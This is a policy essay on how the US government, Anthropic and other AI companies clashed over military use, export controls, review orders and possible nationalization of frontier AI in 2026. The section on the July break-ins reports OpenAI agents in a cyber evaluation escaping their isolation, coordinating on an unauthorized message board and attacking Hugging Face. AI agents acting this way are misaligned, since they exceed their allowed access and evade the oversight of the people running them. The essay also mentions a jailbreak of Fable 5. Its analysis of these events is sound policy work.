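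Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also denied wanting autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials who believed this saw the bans as pointless at best, and objected to a company writing them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who speaks for a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

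Anthropic replied that it was not making military decisions, which Amodei said belonged to the Pentagon. He also said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed this, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the ban, however, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic also claimed to know Claude's failings better than the Pentagon did. At the outset of the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the disagreement as being over who decides what an AI tool can safely do.

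Anthropic's position seems stronger on the right to refuse. A supplier that declines a sale does not hold a veto while its competitors are willing to sell, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. The Pentagon's position would be stronger if only one company had a capability the military needed, as may briefly have been true of Anthropic with Mythos. Even then, the usual response would be a priority order with its legal safeguards, or a new statute, rather than a public ban. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

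The democratic argument also does not support exempting the Pentagon from limits on automated AI research. If elected officials should set the terms, Congress may set them for the military. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" makes legislation more urgent, because it removes the supplier's restrictions and leaves only the law. No federal statute limits how much of a model's training an agency may leave to another model, so under such a clause an agency could use a company's best model to build a successor. Anthropic's two bans did not cover this either, so the terms it was prepared to sign would have let the Pentagon use Claude to automate AI research.

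### A change of supplier

Critics of limits might cite the dispute as an example of the state disregarding a company's caution, and to that extent it supports them, but it does not show limits displacing research into state programs. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not training successor models, and no civilian limit triggered it. California's SB 53 had just taken effect, but according to the court record, the break resulted from Anthropic's own contract terms and its public defense of them. Afterward, the Pentagon bought from OpenAI, xAI and Google rather than moving the work into a government laboratory, and part of the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's newest model.

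The Pentagon could switch suppliers easily because one company had refused while its competitors remained free to sell, which is the main reason to be careful about generalizing from this case. A law that bound every frontier developer would leave the Pentagon without a second supplier for whatever the law forbade. Officials who still wanted the capability would have to ask Congress for an exception, use a contract or a priority order to get around the law, or hire people and build it themselves. Building it themselves would be slow and expensive, so they would probably try the other options first. Hegseth's three-day deadline for Anthropic in 2026 suggests that they would also press hard.

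## How Washington responded to the AI warnings of 2026

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over contract terms, AI companies were also warning about the models themselves. Between June and November 2026 the federal government set up a voluntary review of new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its own for more than two weeks, signed an accord with six companies and put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force. These steps fit the view that warnings lead the government to intervene, but it is harder to show that the warnings caused them, because officials were also worried about hacking and China.

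### From warning to emergency measure

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that a speaker securitizes an issue by claiming that something valued faces a threat to its existence and asking an audience to accept measures that ordinary politics would not permit, such as secrecy or the seizure of property. The threatened thing, which they call the "referent object", is often a state, but it can be an economy, a culture or the environment.

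Making the claim is only a "securitizing move". Securitization succeeds when the audience accepts the claim, so that leaders could justify an emergency measure even if they never carry one out. An executive who warns that AI may escape human control has made a securitizing move, but AI has not been securitized until officials, legislators or voters agree that the danger justifies breaking the normal rules.

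The remedy for AI's dangers depends heavily on what the speaker says is in danger. If it is humanity, the obvious remedy is to limit every developer, including governments, but if it is the United States, the remedy may be to build the technology before anyone else does. An official can therefore accept an executive's claim that AI is dangerous and draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. The fear that limits on private developers will push research into state programs is partly a fear that officials will treat a danger to humanity as a danger to the United States.

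Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritization" for claims about threats above the level of a single state. In a 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, Nathan Sears argued that great powers often fail to act on threats to all of humanity in large part because they are rivals. One example is their failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that Beijing used the language of security to mobilize local governments, companies and the public behind AI. In his account, this language produced enthusiasm and investment, which is not the response that executives who warn about loss of control hope for.

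Thierry Balzacq objected in 2005 that securitization theory explained too little about the audience, whose identity and circumstances determine whether a claim works. Didier Bigo has also criticized the theory, arguing that security often grows out of the routine work of police, border and intelligence agencies, without any dramatic speech. If Bigo is right, officials could take control of AI through licenses and procurement rules without first persuading the public.

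### What danger messages do to opinion

Experiments show that warnings change what people worry about, but there is much less evidence on how warnings affect which policies people support. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether frightened people want a pause, a regulator or a military program.

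An older survey comes closer to that question. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe questioned 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and that it should also cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Many evidently saw no conflict between the two. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, roughly the same share as for university researchers and somewhat more than for technology companies.

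A president who told the public that AI was too dangerous for companies might therefore find it fairly receptive to military control. But opinion may have changed a lot since 2018, and respondents to that survey were not choosing between a limit on companies and a state program.

### The June order and the warning that followed it

Trump dismantled federal safety testing of AI models soon after he returned to office in January 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes his administration's change of course in spring 2026 to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Officials thought the model posed a national security risk, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos identified more than 10,000 critical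 flaws in open-source software in a single month.

The White House drafted an executive order on reviewing AI models and invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead from them. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". According to one source, he saw the order as "just something doomers wanted".

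Others in Trump's coalition wanted to do more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had joined more than 60 allied figures in asking for mandatory testing. The administration was divided over how to respond, and those who wanted to do less prevailed at first by invoking China.

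Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It asked for up to 30 days of early access to advanced models instead of the 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
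2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licenses or preclearance for AI models. In the theory's terms, he accepted that there was a threat but declined the emergency measure.

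Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, its warning about recursive self-improvement, on June 4, two days after the order, so the order cannot have been a response to it. In the post, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to train their own successors autonomously, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and the company planned to raise the subject with lawmakers over the following months. Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

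The order would not have addressed this concern even if it had come later. A model qualifies because of its cyber capabilities, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. A company that kept a model in-house to design its successor would have no planned release, and participation is voluntary anyway. Washington issued the order because models had demonstrated hacking ability, and kept it mild largely because of the rivalry with China.

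Under the order, the NSA sets the threshold in secret, and the government can see a covered model before the developer's other partners do. This makes the NSA better informed about frontier AI, but it doesn't give the agency a research program of its own.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 10 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for governments to be able to block high-risk deployments in four areas, which were cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and autonomous self-improvement. Two days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic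 couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

Lau and colleagues attribute the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Bessent about it. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw the models voluntarily. He refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawal, and the administration then imposed the controls. A known flaw in a model with strong hacking skills explains the order better than Amodei's essay does, although the timing is suggestive and Ojha, in *The AI Kill Switch*, remarks that Amodei had asked for binding regulation and got "a version of it". His company's earlier warnings about Mythos may also have made officials quicker to assume the flaw was serious.

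Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more skeptical, because export law controls the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a person who sends questions to a model doesn't obviously receive the technology inside it. The government could respond that a foreign company might distill the model by training its own model on the answers, but the essay doubted that this possibility alone amounts to a release.

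White House officials at first told WIRED that they would allow the models back only if Anthropic could guarantee that nobody would bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26 the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider. In the same weeks the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted American organizations, and OpenAI complied.

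This was the closest Washington came to an emergency measure in 2026. Officials acted without warning, on secret grounds and against a particular company. But they had not persuaded an audience in the way Buzan and his colleagues describe. A legal technology firm sued because its Canadian developers had lost access, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". The episode fits Bigo's account better, since officials used a licensing power they already had. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June 2 order, too, as a continuation of Trump's reliance on executive discretion.

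A restriction on a company created a small exemption gap, because for a few days government bodies could use a model that the public could not. But the Commerce Department restricted only who could use the models, and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or letting its American staff use the old ones for research. The research that stopped ($\Delta C$ in the displacement test) was mostly whatever the foreign employees would have done with the two models, and there is no sign that a government laboratory took it over.

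Earlier in June, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a slower alternative, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two independent audits a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development, including those of California, New York and Illinois, for three years. Trahan said the export controls proved the need for a law, because officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models.

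### Security agencies told to move faster

Also in June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly. It replaced a Biden memorandum that emphasized civil rights and privacy. The new memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly restrict lawful government use of their tools, a rule many readers took to be aimed at Anthropic. The NSA reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a limited waiver. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum praises the May agreements that put eight companies' AI on classified networks.

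CIA director John Ratcliffe called frontier AI's emerging capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" while arguing that his agency needed the technology quickly, though an AI executive might use much the same comparison to argue for restraint. Ratcliffe said a new procurement process had cut the time for fielding technology from almost three years to about six months.

Like the Pentagon's January memorandum, this one is poor evidence that limits on companies make the state want frontier AI more. The agencies were buying finished models while the companies kept doing the research. Anthropic itself was helping the state use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the company's half-dozen engineers at the NSA were reportedly there for offensive cyber operations.

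### From the July break-ins to the White House accord

The danger was no longer hypothetical after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

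The break-ins came closer than Mythos did to the loss of control that Anthropic and others had warned about, yet Washington's response was more ordinary. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and some House members pressed for faster oversight bills. The administration did not order OpenAI to stop anything, although the company paused some of its own training. If demonstrated danger were enough to produce emergency powers, the break-ins should have produced them more easily than one jailbreak did. Officials may have reacted more strongly to the jailbreak because they could picture a foreign hacker with Fable 5 and already had a legal tool for keeping technology from foreigners.

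Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier, and the employees' letter before it, led to an even milder response. Trump first rejected the idea of guardrails, saying the country needed only a strong and smart president. On September 29 he signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

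The accord is the federal step that warnings of danger influenced most. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its outside auditor is a weaker version of the embedded evaluators he had proposed. He had also asked for limits on the rate of progress, but Trump did not agree to any. Those limits were the part of his proposal most likely to push research into state programs, so without them there was again nothing to displace it.

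### Talking to Beijing

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026).

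An incident channel resembles the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made accidental war less likely, but both sides kept building missiles. The AI channel likewise restricts neither government's research. Still, it is the first American step in 2026 to address AI accidents as a danger the two countries share.

The rivalry with China also constrained Trump's officials less than their speeches suggest. According to Reuters, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had since October 2025 delayed adding more than 100 companies already approved for its export blacklist, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials who cited China as a reason not to regulate American companies were thus holding back some of their own measures against Chinese ones. For at least some of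 them, the race with China was probably both a sincere fear and a convenient argument against regulation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Its findings are due within 120 days, early in 2027. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

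Trump presented the Force as a body that coordinates federal policy, not as a research laboratory. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the interests of all Americans. Clayton must also develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the Force is likely to treat AI as a security matter, although Clayton is a former prosecutor and financial regulator rather than a career intelligence officer. With Michael as a member, the Force could recommend a classified research program in its report, but it was not given the researchers, computing power or money for one and would have to find them.

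The Justice Department then announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The task force will coordinate investigations and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is to pursue misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters, and to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". An AI company that let a model train its own successor would not be an obvious target.

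Trump's preferred name for AI works against securitization. He has ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in official communications, and in late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes this as an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image, which voters had made clear in the midterms. Emergency powers over AI would be easier to justify if the public feared it.

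The midterm results could change the government's approach to AI. In *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak expects Democrats to open investigations that will make companies more wary of cooperating with Trump. That could weaken the informal arrangements that have given his administration most of its influence over AI companies.

### The argument over nationalization

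Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in March. He said that if Silicon Valley expected to take everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, its technology would be nationalized, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Elon Musk called it a good point. Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so Karp had an interest in telling other companies to do the same. His argument is about resentment over jobs and defiance of the military, and has little to do with safety rules, which a company could follow and still supply the Pentagon.

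Sacks blamed the laboratories' warnings more directly. After Anthropic's June 4 post, he wrote that the company compared its technology to nuclear weapons, warned that it could end humanity and raced ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he concluded, according to Outlook Business. He was accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy in asking for government intervention. People have read this as a warning that companies invite a takeover by stressing danger, but the quoted post doesn't go that far. Gary Marcus, a psychologist skeptical of the industry's claims, thought Anthropic was advertising an option to pause that it didn't plan to use, ahead of an expected stock market listing.

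In the longer version of his October 30 column, Spencer Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman suspects that some of these forecasts are sales talk, but he treats the possibility of extinction as grounds for expropriating the AI companies.

He also attacks a bill Anthropic has proposed, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people at a time. This is uncharitable because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful.

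Ackerman wants the owners to receive nothing and suggests using the Defense Production Act, but the act no longer lets the government requisition property. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. A reader pointed out to Ackerman that France paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. To own Anthropic or OpenAI outright, the US government would need a new statute and several hundred billion dollars, or it would face a constitutional fight it would probably lose.

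Sanders has proposed a cheaper route, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). Sanders argues mainly that the companies built AI from humanity's collective work, so the public should share in the profits, and puts less weight on the technology's danger.

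Public ownership could weaken a limit on AI research, since a government that owned half of an AI company would profit from faster development while enforcing the rules. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. A later president would inherit the voting shares and might use them to give the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Sanders's separate bill to ban superintelligence would reduce this risk only if it also bound the government.

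Members of the Trump administration have also discussed government stakes in AI companies. Sam Altman went to the White House in June to talk about giving the government equity in OpenAI, reportedly 5 percent, to start a public wealth fund. The government already held about 10 percent of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it unusual power over the company's operations. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization has already begun through such stakes, procurement and export controls. He adds that a small public stake could help the companies, which need public trust and political cover. If he is right, AI companies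 have reasons to invite state involvement even if no one limits their research.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He thinks both replace competition with the judgment of officials, who would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers a mix of broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. One of the firmest opponents of state control therefore sees ordinary rules for companies as a substitute for nationalization, whereas the displacement claim holds that such rules would cause it.

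Altman said in March that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, were a government project. He added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. No federal law then limited what his company could develop, and he gave no sign that he was thinking of one.

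## Proposals for a single government project to build advanced AI

When Altman made that remark, a former employee of his, a federal commission and two security consultants had already called for or predicted a government project. All of them used the Manhattan Project as a reference point, but none centered the plan on a government laboratory. They mostly wanted the government to direct the companies' researchers and the use of their machines.

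### Three proposals

The best-known proposal is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), though it is mainly a forecast. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, predicts that officials will become alarmed as companies get close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the government will be in charge in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

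Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with the laboratories somewhat as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that includes the cloud companies. The researchers might not become government employees. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to hold a finished one, so he calls this arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing went from bombers to the 707 airliner.

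Automated AI research is central to Aschenbrenner's plan. The project's leaders would manage about a hundred million automated researchers, which he expects to make a decade's progress in a year. The government would be deliberately speeding up the research that limits on civilian developers aim to slow.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made a similar proposal the first recommendation of its November 2024 report. It urged Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to The Washington Times (2024). Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* recounts that the recommendation startled AI policy researchers, partly because the commission is well respected in Washington.

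The commission's specific steps are about buying from private companies, although the name suggests a secret laboratory. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon would also give AI programs a "DX" rating, which puts them first in line for scarce parts and materials. Congress has not set up such a project.

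*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes furthest into the practical details. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators and data center builders. The Harrises would probably put the Energy Department in charge because of its expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear proliferation.

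Most of the specialists consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. The department would therefore leave the research to companies and oversee security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for better models in return for profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

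Harris and Harris also want the project to work with offensive intelligence operations from the start and to actively delay China's progress, which no company could lawfully do on its own.

### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024 that the government would probably never need a merged project. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. The companies that own several frontier laboratories are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI teams are bound up with the rest of their business. The government can also get most of what it wants by milder means, which Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization. They describe ladders of increasing control, without recommending them:

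| Area | A mild step | A stronger step | Close to ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring data | Regular inspections | Officials stationed permanently in the laboratory |
| Management | Government advisers | Seats on the board | Government approval of executives |
| Research | One-off contracts | Long-term partnerships | A federal agency absorbs the teams |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Approval before large runs | A ban above some threshold |

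A civilian limit on AI development, such as a rule requiring approval before a large training run, restricts the company and also gives the state a say in its research. Such a limit would not push the research into a separate program, but it could involve the state in the companies' work, especially if a security agency gave the approvals. A civilian regulator with no procurement role would reduce that risk.

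US actions in 2026 were much closer to Cheng and Katzke's predictions than to Aschenbrenner's. The government used export controls, classified contracts and early access to new models, and it discussed equity stakes, but it did not try to merge any laboratories. However, the dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet passed.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues from history that the US government mostly buys the technologies its armies depend on, such as electricity, steel, explosives and computers, and is often not the largest customer. The comparison works less well if a single laboratory gets far ahead, because the army could not switch to an equally good supplier, as it can with steel.

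### Money and machines

A security agency that wanted to do frontier research itself would have to compete with companies that spend heavily. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The table compares this with approximate public budgets.

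| Spending | Amount | Share of the four companies' plans |
|---|---|---|
| National defense, as Congress authorized it for fiscal 2026 | $901 billion | 124% |
| The Manhattan or Apollo project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $100 billion | 14% |
| The Energy Department's whole annual budget | $50 billion | 7% |
| The Pentagon's four frontier AI agreements of 2025, combined ceiling | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |

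The historical figure is Aschenbrenner's estimate, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, that each project peaked at 0.4 percent of national output. The four AI agreements together equal less than ten hours of the companies' spending. The defense budget is larger than the companies' planned spending, but it also has to cover soldiers, ships, fuel and all other defense costs.

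Harris and Harris compared the cost of a government project with the $300 billion that the big cloud companies were expected to spend in 2025, and concluded that the government could hardly pay for all of it. The comparison overstates the difficulty, because most of the companies' new data centers will serve customers, and a state program would not need those. Industry estimates put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at very roughly $50 billion, chips included. That is about the Energy Department's annual budget but only about 6 percent of the defense authorization, so Congress could fund one if it were alarmed enough.

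The government does not have such a machine now. The largest operating AI data center is Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The Energy Department's three fastest established supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, together draw about 93 megawatts on a standard benchmark. The comparison is rough because it sets one site's capacity against measured consumption, but the real gap is probably wider than tenfold because the department's machines use older chips that its scientists also need for other work.

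El Capitan is the most relevant of the three for a secret program, since it simulates nuclear weapons at Livermore. On a benchmark that uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI training, it has reached about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. The time it would need to reach the threshold in California's frontier AI law is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.7 \times 10^{19}} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

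or about 68 days. A weapons laboratory could therefore train a model large enough to count as frontier under that law, if El Capitan did nothing else and training ran as smoothly as the benchmark, which it wouldn't. A run ten times larger would take nearly two years.

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. At about 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling, it would need about 200 megawatts, a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. The department is building it with Nvidia and Oracle, so the government also depends on private firms to expand its computing capacity.

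Automated AI research also needs computing power both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. A classified program with barely enough computing power to train one good model would have little left for the thousands of smaller tests that improve the next one.

### People, clearances and the law

The ordinary federal pay scale for civil servants stops just short of $200,000 a year. Contractors can pay more, but the law limits the pay that most federal contracts will reimburse to about $670,000 per employee for 2025. Agencies may make exceptions for scientists with scarce skills. The best AI researchers can earn many times that limit. Paying 300 of them $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 3 percent of the price of a large data center, so the rules on pay are a bigger obstacle than the money.

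Security clearances would be harder to fix. Harris and Harris report that a large share of the researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom the government could not clear in the usual way. Excluding them would deprive the project of much of its talent, but admitting them would undermine its main purpose. Harris and Harris also think the official clearance process is far too slow and would use private background checks instead. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave, which would make recruitment harder.

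Automation could weaken these obstacles. An agency would need fewer people as AI systems did more of the research, and Harris and Harris think a laboratory's most advanced work might eventually depend on a few people, or even one. An agency with a copy of the best model and a large cluster would then have most of the workforce it needed. The Pentagon has already run Claude on its own networks. But Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI development tasks in 2026, so an agency would still need experienced researchers for the rest. The shortage of people should ease as models improve, but computing power may become scarcer.

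The legal route to a merged project is uncertain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, but that lawyers dispute whether this would be legal, especially without support from Congress or the courts. A merger of rival companies would also need antitrust clearance or a special exemption, and shareholders would expect payment.

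Harris and Harris also want Congress to provide funding that does not expire at the end of each fiscal year, so that the project would not have to stop whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. They doubt that Congress would approve very large sums until AI had shown abilities like those of a weapon of mass destruction, and they think it would be too late by then to build a secure project.

The only kind of project the government could set up quickly is one in which companies work under contracts and orders. A state laboratory could produce useful classified models now, but it would be years behind the leading companies unless one of them gave it a model. A merged project is possible after a serious shock and a new statute, but it would still consist mostly of company staff using company machines. Whether a limit binds contractors therefore matters a great deal.

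### Would a state project be safer?

Corin Katzke also co-wrote the most direct argument against a government race, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). It starts from the assumptions of people who want a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

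The first risk is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished. The racing state could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not know about the project, did not understand what was at stake, or thought they could still win. Keeping the project secret looks unlikely, since everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its energy use would reveal it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

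The second is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI could deliver a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other states to catch up. People would also be most likely to lose control of it during such rapid growth. The third is that whoever commanded a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower domestic institutions, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

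They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Let $R$ be the value to a state of mutual restraint, $T$ the value of racing while the other holds back, $P$ the value of a race between both, and $S$ the value of holding back while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, $T$ is greater than $R$, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman think that even the winner would face those dangers, which makes $R$ greater than $T$. But a state would still rather race than be the only one to stop, so $P$ is greater than $S$. If it puts the chance that the other side will hold back at $p$, it should hold back too when

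$$p \ge \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}.$$

As an illustration, a state's payoff might be 4 if both states hold back ($R$), 3 if only the other does ($T$), 2 if neither does ($P$) and 0 if it alone does ($S$). With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will too. Inspections would raise each state's confidence that the other was holding back. A law that stopped companies but exempted the Pentagon would probably lower Beijing's confidence that the United States was doing so.

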